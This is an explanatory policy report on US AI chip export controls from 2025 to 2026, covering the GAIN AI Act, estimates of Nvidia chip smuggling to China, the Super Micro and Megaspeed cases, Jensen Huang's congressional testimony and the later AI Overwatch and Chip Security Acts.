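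| Notice to American buyers | 15 business days, with price and quantity | 15 days | 15 business days, without confidential terms |
| Meaning of "backlog" | Undefined | Documented orders running late | Documented orders running late |
| Exemption for trusted American companies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for BIS's detailed rules | 90 days | 120 days | 90 days |

The fixed list included China, Hong Kong, Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes. The bills also applied to companies headquartered in those places, so Alibaba would have needed a licence for chips delivered to Singapore. Trusted American companies could send chips to their own data centres in any country not on the list without the usual licence.

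### How an order for 10,000 H20s would have passed through the procedure

Suppose that Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a cloud company in Shanghai under the U.S. Senate bill of November 2025.

1. Nvidia publishes a notice offering the chips to American buyers and waits at least 15 business days. It does not have to name the Chinese customer or reveal the price.
2. A university in Ohio asks for 500 chips and a neocloud in Texas asks for 2,000. Nvidia must put both ahead of the Shanghai company.
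3. Each has 15 business days to take "material steps" towards the purchase. The neocloud signs a contract but the university cannot find the money, which leaves 8,000 chips for Shanghai.
4. Nvidia checks for overdue American orders, including orders for comparable chips that use a similar production process or supply. It finds that a company in Virginia ordered 40 H200s and that they are two months late.
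5. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H20, so BIS would probably consider it comparable. Nvidia cannot certify that it has no backlog, and BIS has to refuse the licence for all 8,000 H20s.

If the 40 H200s were on time, Nvidia would still have to certify that it could not reasonably foresee the Shanghai sale causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American buyers within the next year. It would also have to certify that the Chinese customer was not getting a better price or better terms than Americans. Nvidia could then apply for the licence, about six weeks after publishing the notice, but BIS could still refuse it for other reasons.

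The procedure was stricter than a right of first refusal because the bill set no minimum size for a backlog. One late order for 40 chips could block a sale of 8,000 chips, even if no American buyer wanted those 8,000.

The September amendment required American buyers to match the terms offered to the foreign customer, and the House bill kept that rule. The Senate bill of November omitted it and protected pricing data from publication, so BIS would have had to decide what an American buyer must pay and how it would find out.

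### The association's practical objections

Neuffer (2025), the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to congressional leaders on 5 September that companies would find it "virtually impossible" to make the required certification. Chipmakers produce many chips to order, and he warned that the normal production time might count as a backlog, and that an American buyer might be able to hold up an export indefinitely by expressing interest in the chips. He also objected that sellers would have to publish confidential prices, and that the licence requirement would extend to more than 140 additional countries and to chips for gaming consoles.

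These were mostly fair readings of the September text. It did not define a backlog, and it required sellers to publish the price and quantity. It also had no exception for gaming hardware, so Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card would have needed a licence for export to most of the world.

The November Senate bill fixed much of this. It counted an order as part of a backlog only if the order specified a quantity, price and delivery time and the seller could not fill it within standard lead times. It required buyers to follow up their requests and let sellers keep commercial terms private. The new licence requirement no longer covered gaming chips or buyers from outside the countries of concern.

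A single overdue order could still stop a sale, and Nvidia has so many American customers that some orders will run late even when chips are plentiful. Neuffer had also complained that the amendment would write outdated performance thresholds into law, and the November bill did not fix this. It let BIS add thresholds after three years but not raise or remove the existing ones, so the law would have covered more and more ordinary data-centre chips as the technology improved.

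### Were American buyers short of chips?

Nvidia said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says we never deprive American customers in order to serve the*. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* agreed, relying partly on Nvidia's own assurance.

On an earnings call on 27 August, a week before Nvidia denied that there was a shortage, Jensen Huang told investors, "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s sold out." Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill, quoted the remark in a letter to senators. It also cited reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked out about 12 months ahead in late 2024, and forecasts that the packaging of advanced chips would remain a bottleneck through 2028.

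Huang's statement is strong evidence that chips were scarce in August, since it came from the seller and covered older models as well as the newest. But it doesn't show how long customers were waiting. A manufacturer that sells all its output months ahead can still deliver every order on the agreed date, and would then have no backlog under the November definition. Neither Nvidia's statements nor Neuffer's letter gave delivery times, and the 12-month figure was already about a year old.

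A shortage also does not prove that exports to China caused it. Nvidia said that selling the H20 had "no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products". This was plausible for the H20s it had written off in the spring, because it had already made them. It was less plausible for new H20s because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out, chips for China use the same scarce memory and packaging lines as chips for American customers.

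Sales figures suggest that by the autumn Chinese orders were taking almost no supply from American buyers. The H20 made up about 10% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025, enough to compete noticeably for memory and packaging, but it brought in only about $50 million in the quarter to October.

The sponsors therefore had good evidence that chips were scarce but a weak case that legal exports were causing the scarcity in late 2025. Their proposal made more sense as a precaution, because the administration was considering sales of a Blackwell chip designed for China, and a large order for that chip would have competed directly with American demand.

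Americans for Responsible Innovation answered Nvidia's denial by arguing that if there was no shortage, the company could easily make the certification and keep exporting. This counters the claim that the bill would close the Chinese market altogether. But it assumes that a market with no general shortage also has no late orders, which is a much stricter condition.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* recommended focusing instead on clean energy for data centres and on attracting AI engineers. An American company without enough electricity would gain little from priority access to chips.

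### The comparison with the diffusion rule and the charge of protectionism

Nvidia called the bill "just another variation of the AI Diffusion Rule" and said it would restrict competition worldwide in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips. In another statement, Nvidia said the Diffusion Rule was based on "doomer science fiction" and accused "pundits" of misleading Congress about supply in order to overturn President Trump's AI Action Plan.

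The comparison had some basis in September, when the amendment would have required licences for most of the world. Even then, the proposal had no national quotas and no controls on model weights, and its priority rule did not apply to sales to most countries. A buyer in Thailand, which is in none of the three partner groups, would have needed a licence, but Nvidia would not have had to offer the buyer's chips to Americans first unless American intelligence officials made Thailand a country of concern. By November the new licence requirement covered only buyers from about two dozen countries of concern, and the exemption for trusted companies would have relaxed existing rules elsewhere.

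Neuffer also warned that foreign customers would see American suppliers as unreliable and turn to competitors. The September definition of a country of concern gave these customers reason to worry, because a buyer could not know whether American intelligence officials suspected its government of planning to host a Chinese base. The fixed list of countries in the later bills removed that uncertainty. The warning still applied to Chinese buyers, since one late American order could hold up their deliveries, but the bill was intended to make them wait.

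CSIS and Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) objected that the bill would protect American chip buyers more than national security. The bill's text supports this objection. Whether a Chinese company could buy an H20 would depend on how many American buyers were waiting for similar chips, not on what the company might do with it. The restriction would be tightest during a shortage and loosen in a slump, when China could buy the most.

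The sponsors were open about the commercial aim. Banks called the measure "simply an American first amendment", and Warren said small businesses and startups should not have to wait behind China's technology giants, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Moolenaar made the same case for the House bill in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill aims to protect America's leadership in AI chips*. Supporters argued that giving American companies more computing power than Chinese ones was itself a security benefit. That is reasonable if the chips are scarce and Americans want them, but BIS could refuse dangerous exports whether or not an American had ordered the chips.

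### Why Microsoft and Amazon supported it

Unlike Nvidia, two of its largest customers supported the bill. Microsoft did so publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud division privately told Senate staff of their support, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. The AI developer Anthropic was also in favour. Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) noted that Meta and Google had taken no position by mid-November.

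The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* emphasised Microsoft and Amazon's obvious motive, better access to chips. But both companies already bought enormous quantities, and China was receiving very few of the chips they wanted. Priority over Chinese customers would have helped them much more if Washington later allowed large sales of newer chips to China. The bill also gave the cloud companies no priority over American startups, because it barred officials from choosing between American buyers.

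investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports to secure US* (2025) pointed to the exemption for trusted companies, and the bill's text makes this the more convincing explanation. Since 2023 American cloud companies had needed licences to send advanced chips to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A trusted company could have shipped them without a licence if it kept ownership and control of them. It would have had to meet security standards and undergo yearly checks, and investors from countries of concern could have owned no more than 10% of it.

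The main limit was that a trusted company could not have put most of its computing power abroad. It could have placed up to half in a single country outside the list, whereas the diffusion rule's universal approval had allowed only 7% in a country such as India. Microsoft and Amazon would have gained much of the freedom that the diffusion rule had offered approved operators, without its per-country limit.

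American cloud companies might also have gained Chinese customers. The bill restricted shipments of chips but did not mention remote access, so a Chinese company that could not buy chips could still have rented them from an American cloud company in Malaysia. The priority rule in the U.S. Senate bill also exempted chips made only for internal use, which could have helped cloud companies that design their own processors. These benefits don't prove what motivated Microsoft or Amazon, but both had commercial reasons to support a bill that would have reduced Nvidia's sales.

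### White House opposition and the final defence bill

By late September, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted American chips to dominate world markets and feared the measure would conflict with its recent agreements on chip sales to China. Sacks argued separately that China was quickly reducing its dependence on American chips, and that the United States would lose to Huawei unless it let its companies sell more widely.

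The senators kept the GAIN AI Act anyway, in a package of amendments that they treated as uncontroversial. On 9 October they passed the defence bill by 77 votes to 20. The vote shows that few senators were willing to reject the whole bill because of the Act, but it doesn't show how many would have voted for the Act alone.

The House had passed its own defence bill in September without the measure. Moolenaar had submitted a similar amendment to the House Rules Committee, but it never reached a floor vote. Whether the final bill included the measure therefore depended on negotiators from the two chambers.

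Trump had taken no public position by mid-November. On 20 November, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject the GAIN AI Act. Some officials considered it unnecessary because the Commerce Department could already restrict chip exports. In early December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that two people familiar with the negotiations expected the final defence bill to omit the act. MeriTalk later confirmed the omission.

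Determined opposition from the White House is the most likely reason the negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act but kept restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology. The Senate had added both measures to the defence bill and the House version had neither, so the Act's absence from the House version does not fully explain its removal.

Part of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act became regulation in January 2026, when BIS eased its restrictions on H200 sales to China and required exporters to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones.

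### What is known about Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia publicly attacked the GAIN AI Act in several statements in the first week of September. In one, it appealed directly to the administration by presenting the act as an attempt to overturn Trump's AI plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote to the leaders of both chambers asking them to keep the measure out of the final defence bill, and sent copies of the letter to each party's leaders on seven committees.

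There is less evidence about private lobbying. A year later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) stated that Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove the measure. The article named no source for this and described no meetings. Huang had access to Trump and had met him in July about the H20, but that was before Banks and Warren proposed the amendment.

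Nvidia may have persuaded the White House to oppose the bill. This is an inference from the fact that Sacks was pressing senators within weeks of the company's statements, and that Nvidia and the White House both argued that restrictions would weaken American leadership in AI. But the administration also had its own reasons to want the measure removed, because it had already agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and the bill could have blocked those sales.

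## May 2025 to December 2026: what became known about chip smuggling

In May 2025, the month BIS announced the repeal of the diffusion rule, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted Nvidia's AI chips. Between then and December 2026, researchers estimated that several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally, and American prosecutors brought charges over servers worth billions of dollars. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them.

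Some of the evidence was public before Huang spoke. In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case involving servers worth $390 million. K. Shanmugam, a Singaporean minister, said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that he did not know whether they had stayed in Malaysia, according to Fortune (2025). Journalists had also interviewed people selling banned Nvidia chips in China in 2024. Huang was wrong to say in May 2025 that there was no evidence of large-scale smuggling, though he could reasonably have said that no court had confirmed it.

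### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

A few weeks later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

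CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots of chips from resellers outside China and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from chipmakers or server makers, and re-export part of what they bought. The researchers gave each unknown quantity, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, a range of plausible values. They then drew random values from these ranges many times to get a spread of possible totals for the chips smuggled.

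CNAS based many of these ranges on press reports. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Sellers' descriptions of their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a newer study, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

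Epoch AI estimated smuggling from both ends of the supply chain. At the export end, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The result depends most on the assumed detection rate. If investigators and journalists had detected 80% of all smuggling, 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000, compared with 2.8 million if they had detected only 10%. Epoch AI's central assumption was 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

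For its estimate from the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. Both numbers are very uncertain. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents, total to end of 2025 |
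|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | used the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI followed the CNAS method for the Chinese end of the trade. They also relied on many of the same news reports. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and no court has decided either.

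If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. They had three times the total processing speed of all the H20s China had imported before the April 2025 restriction, and amounted to 13 times the three-year quota the diffusion rule would have given a country such as Poland. Export controls therefore withheld less from China than Nvidia's sales figures suggest.

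The smuggling trade also casts doubt on Nvidia's argument that Huawei would fill the gap if American companies could not sell to China. Smuggled servers could cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers are unlikely to have paid that much if Huawei could have supplied enough good chips, so the prices are further evidence that China was short of computing power.

### Prosecutions

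American prosecutors charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations between President Trump's return to office and 17 November 2026, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026).

In the largest case, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two other people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. That company, called Company-1 in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

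Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures, that is roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents. Around the same time, Huang denied that there was any evidence of diversion.

The defendants allegedly deceived two sets of inspectors. When the manufacturer audited Company-1 in August 2025, the defendants showed the auditors some of the thousands of non-working replica servers they had prepared. They later reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

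Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reported, and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. The camera footage is strong evidence of the deception, but the total quantity of servers diverted is less certain. Prosecutors gave a dollar figure for shipments to China only for those three weeks, so Epoch AI assumed the whole scheme diverted servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

Most of the other cases are far smaller. Epoch AI cites a plea deal in the case against a company called Hao Global as evidence that 1,776 H100s reached China. In another case, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and ship them through Thailand. Law enforcement also stopped the shipment of ten supercomputers containing H100s, and of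 50 H200s that the government now wants to confiscate.

There were few cases partly because BIS had little money to look for them. Its budget for export enforcement was $55 million a year, while CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three deals reported in the press.

### Press investigations and trade records

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors offering banned Nvidia chips online and spoke to 25 of them. The sellers could advertise openly because selling these chips is legal inside China. Many sellers told journalists that they used shell companies abroad and labelled shipments as tea or toys.

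One report from that year describes a broker, using the name William, who arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company. According to a passage that Epoch AI quotes, the order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. The report relies heavily on the anonymous broker and does not establish what the inspectors knew about the buyer.

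The Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 licence requirement was in force. One seller handled almost $400 million. Buyers most wanted the B200, which has about 15 times the processing speed of the H20, so legal H20s would have been a poor substitute. This weakens any argument by Nvidia's supporters that cutting off legal sales encouraged smuggling, though Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the H20 restriction.

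The figures in these reports cannot be added together because some of the servers that the Financial Times described may be the same ones that prosecutors later counted in the Super Micro case.

Public records give firmer but much lower figures. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS counted only chips that documents mentioned explicitly, so the real numbers are almost certainly higher. Its findings confirm that restricted chips were still reaching China, but they don't cover enough chips to confirm an estimate of hundreds of thousands.

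### Megaspeed

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business and was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to Chinese companies' purchases in other countries. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) summarises New York Times findings about the following weeks. About three weeks after the rule, a holding company owned by Megaspeed executive Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singaporean company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

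The change of ownership may have had an ordinary commercial reason, but it mattered legally because suppliers could ship chips to a Singaporean company without a licence.

Megaspeed then secured a large customer commitment from Alibaba and raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, traced a financing link between the two companies through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Megaspeed bought hardware directly from Nvidia and from Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The US government had blacklisted Inspur but did not forbid selling AI chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States.

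The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. According to McGuire, Megaspeed still received Nvidia chips from other suppliers after Nvidia listed it.

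In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly re-exported them to China or made them available to Chinese companies. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier.

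Bloomberg reported soon afterwards that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth $4.6 billion by November 2025, but that Nvidia's own survey of Megaspeed's sites had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 may have been in storage or at other sites. Epoch AI included them in its list of allegations, but its model allowed for the possibility that none had gone to China.

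The government's handling of the case is also in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report about the Commerce Department's inquiry. Eight days later, the Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement that Justice had taken the lead after the June 2025 inspection, and they did not mention a lawyer. In both accounts Commerce gave up its leading role, but for different reasons.

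The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary in late November 2026, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier.

On 8 December prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. They allege that Shuwei Shao conspired with Liaw and another defendant. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive. He allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged to have the servers shipped to China. Prosecutors say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reports that prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part.

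The new indictment could affect Epoch AI's estimate, which treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate buyers with different suppliers. If the Super Micro defendants also supplied Megaspeed, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and says Alice Huang has had no role there since August 2025 (Constantin 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). Nvidia also denies wrongdoing and points out that it voluntarily blocked Megaspeed before the government blacklisted the company or formally told Nvidia that sales to it needed a licence. Jensen Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Some US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. He told senators that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and did not think he had given her sensitive company information.

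### Would location verification have caught the chips?

A location check based on signal delay would have worked well against the false end user in the Super Micro case. A replica server could not have replied, even with a convincing serial number, because it has no working GPU or secret key. The real servers could not have replied from China quickly enough to appear to be in Southeast Asia. If their new owners had kept them offline, officials with a list of exported chips would have noticed that thousands never replied.

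Company-1 could have claimed the servers were still in storage. An inspector could then have picked a few and asked staff to switch them on. By then the first shipments would have been in China, but BIS could have stopped the later orders.

Resale through a chain of brokers is harder to prove. A location check would have shown that a chip was missing, and sales records would have identified its first buyer, but the check would not have shown which later owner sold it to China. Some chips that did not respond would also have belonged to honest buyers who had never registered. CNAS recommended requiring sellers to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changed owners, which would have helped identify later owners. Neither location checks nor these notices would have found the older chips already in China, whose owners had no reason to install new software.

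Location checks can test only some of the allegations against an offshore data centre such as Megaspeed's. Regular checks could have shown whether the 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs were running in Southeast Asia, which was still in dispute a year after Bloomberg's report, but not who controlled Megaspeed. If the company was a front for a Chinese company, every chip could have passed its location check while being used by a buyer that the rules excluded.

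Location verification would not have caught companies renting chips remotely, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. These rentals were usually legal, and Epoch AI left them out of its smuggling estimate. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, referred to reports of such rentals in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A rule against remote access has to rely on cloud companies to identify their customers. On 16 November 2026 BIS barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they could not buy. It also began requiring licences to export AI chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

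### Huang's testimony in December 2026

Huang first changed his position in private, when members of two House committees questioned him for about 11 hours on 1 December 2026. In his prepared statement he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang had agreed under oath by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had gone there. The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling them.

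Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff look at some servers that were still in their boxes, and that Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on the list. He also made his first public admission about smuggling. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

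Accounts of the hearing differ on when Huang learned of the suspicions about Megaspeed. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he learned of the government's investigation in 2024, while The Straits Times reported that he first learned in 2025 that the company might be diverting chips. If the earlier date is right, he knew that the government suspected one of his customers when he said there was no evidence of diversion.

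Huang blamed the complicated supply chain between Nvidia and the data centres, and said the leak was probably at the "customer's customer's customer". This fits the Super Micro case, in which the defendants allegedly deceived the server maker's compliance staff. It is a weaker defence in the Megaspeed case, because Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and held Nvidia certification. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he did not give them a number.

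## 2026: the chip bills in Congress and Nvidia's change of position

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told senators that he believed smugglers were moving Nvidia's chips. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of an annual defence bill containing three chip measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the fastest chips to China and let Congress review sales of slower ones. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some safeguard against diversion, and the MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

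In 2025 Nvidia attacked the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators left the act out of the defence bill. By December 2026 the company was saying it trusted Congress to set limits on exports, and it had told some foreign customers that they must verify where their chips were.

### How the AI Overwatch Act would work

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the act in December 2025, the same month President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Jim Banks, a sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, led the effort in the Senate. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, supporters modelled the procedure on the one Congress has used to review arms sales since 1976.

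In June 2026 Mast offered an updated text as an amendment to the defence bill, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It divided data-centre chips into two classes. BIS would have to refuse every application to send a *restricted* chip to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to any company headquartered there. A *covered* chip would need a licence, which Congress would have time to review first.

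A chip was restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) was 21,000 or more, the same threshold BIS had set in January for its easier review of sales to China. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the threshold was 4,800, or lower if the chip had a high performance density.

| Chip | TPP | On the market before 2026 | Treatment of a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Yes | Licence, with review by Congress |
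| H200 | about 15,830 | Yes | Licence, with review by Congress |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Yes | Refusal |
| A new chip as fast as the H200 | about 15,830 | No | Refusal |

Despite its low TPP, the H20 needed a licence because of its memory bandwidth. The stricter limit for new chips would have stopped Nvidia from designing a Blackwell chip for China slowed to the speed of an H200. The company could still have designed a successor to the H20 with a TPP just below 2,400.

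Suppose that Alibaba wanted to buy 10,000 H200s under the June text.

1. Any existing licence for the sale would end on the day the act became law. BIS would then refuse all new applications until two weeks after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.
2. BIS would send two congressional committees the application, including the number of chips, the buyer's name and the conditions of the licence.
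3. It would certify that enforceable safeguards kept Alibaba from helping China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, even indirectly. It would also certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans, weaken the American lead in installed computing power or harm national security.
4. Congress would have 30 days to enact a joint resolution against the sale, or 60 days if BIS sent the application between 10 July and 7 September.
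5. If Congress did not act, BIS could issue the licence.

Congress would have difficulty using its review to block a sale that the president wanted. He could veto a joint resolution blocking the sale, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of them.

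The certifications would be a bigger obstacle. Chinese law can require companies to assist the security services, and BIS would have to explain how the licence dealt with that. A strict reading of the condition about installed computing power would rule out almost any large sale, since every chip sent to China narrows the American lead a little. But officials of the same administration would make the certifications, and they could reasonably decide that 10,000 chips were too few to matter. Congress would at least learn how many chips each buyer was getting, which senators could not learn from Huang in the case of Megaspeed.

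Mast's text also revived parts of the GAIN AI Act. Its certification about American supply served the same purpose as the earlier bill's priority rule, but one late order would not automatically stop a sale. It also restored the exemption for trusted American companies, with the same main limits on computing power abroad and foreign ownership.

The required strategy would have made the administration address Nvidia's main argument for selling to China. The administration would have had to say whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones, and to estimate, where feasible, what China could do in AI with only its own chips and equipment.

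White House opposition began early. *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*, a news report from January 2026, described a social media campaign against the bill. The conservative activist Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied "Correct" to a post claiming that Anthropic's chief executive had hired former Biden staffers to push the issue. Mast answered by praising Trump for keeping Blackwell chips from China. The ban on Blackwell sales matched Trump's policy, but the June text would also have cancelled the H200 licences that his administration had granted.

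### What the Chip Security Act became in committee

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 to approve a revised Chip Security Act, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Chairman Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed confidence that chips would not reach the Chinese military. Six days before the vote, the bill's two lead sponsors had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to start on some of its measures without waiting for a law. They conceded that "no tool is foolproof", according to Senator Cotton's office (2026).

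The 2025 bill had called for location verification. The revised bill called for a "chip security mechanism", a much broader term. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the House bill, filed a slightly later version for the defence bill on 28 June. His text, which has the same title as Mast's (the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)), accepts four kinds of mechanism:

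- *Inspections:* periodic audits or stock counts at the buyer's approved site.
- *Attestation:* periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, one of its subsidiaries, or another firm that the commerce secretary considers reliable.
- *Signal delay:* "ping-based location verification" with a trusted landmark server.
- *Other methods:* anything else that the secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden country.

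The commerce secretary chooses among them and can set different requirements for different regions and companies. A Malaysian neocloud might have to answer signals from a landmark server, while Microsoft might only have to sign a statement about its data centre in Ireland. This would concentrate the effort where smuggling is more likely.

The secretary could also choose inspections everywhere, and then no chip would need a location check based on signal delay. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used replica servers to get past inspections. Rehman points out that the word "periodic" does not require inspectors to arrive at random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner might have time to prepare.

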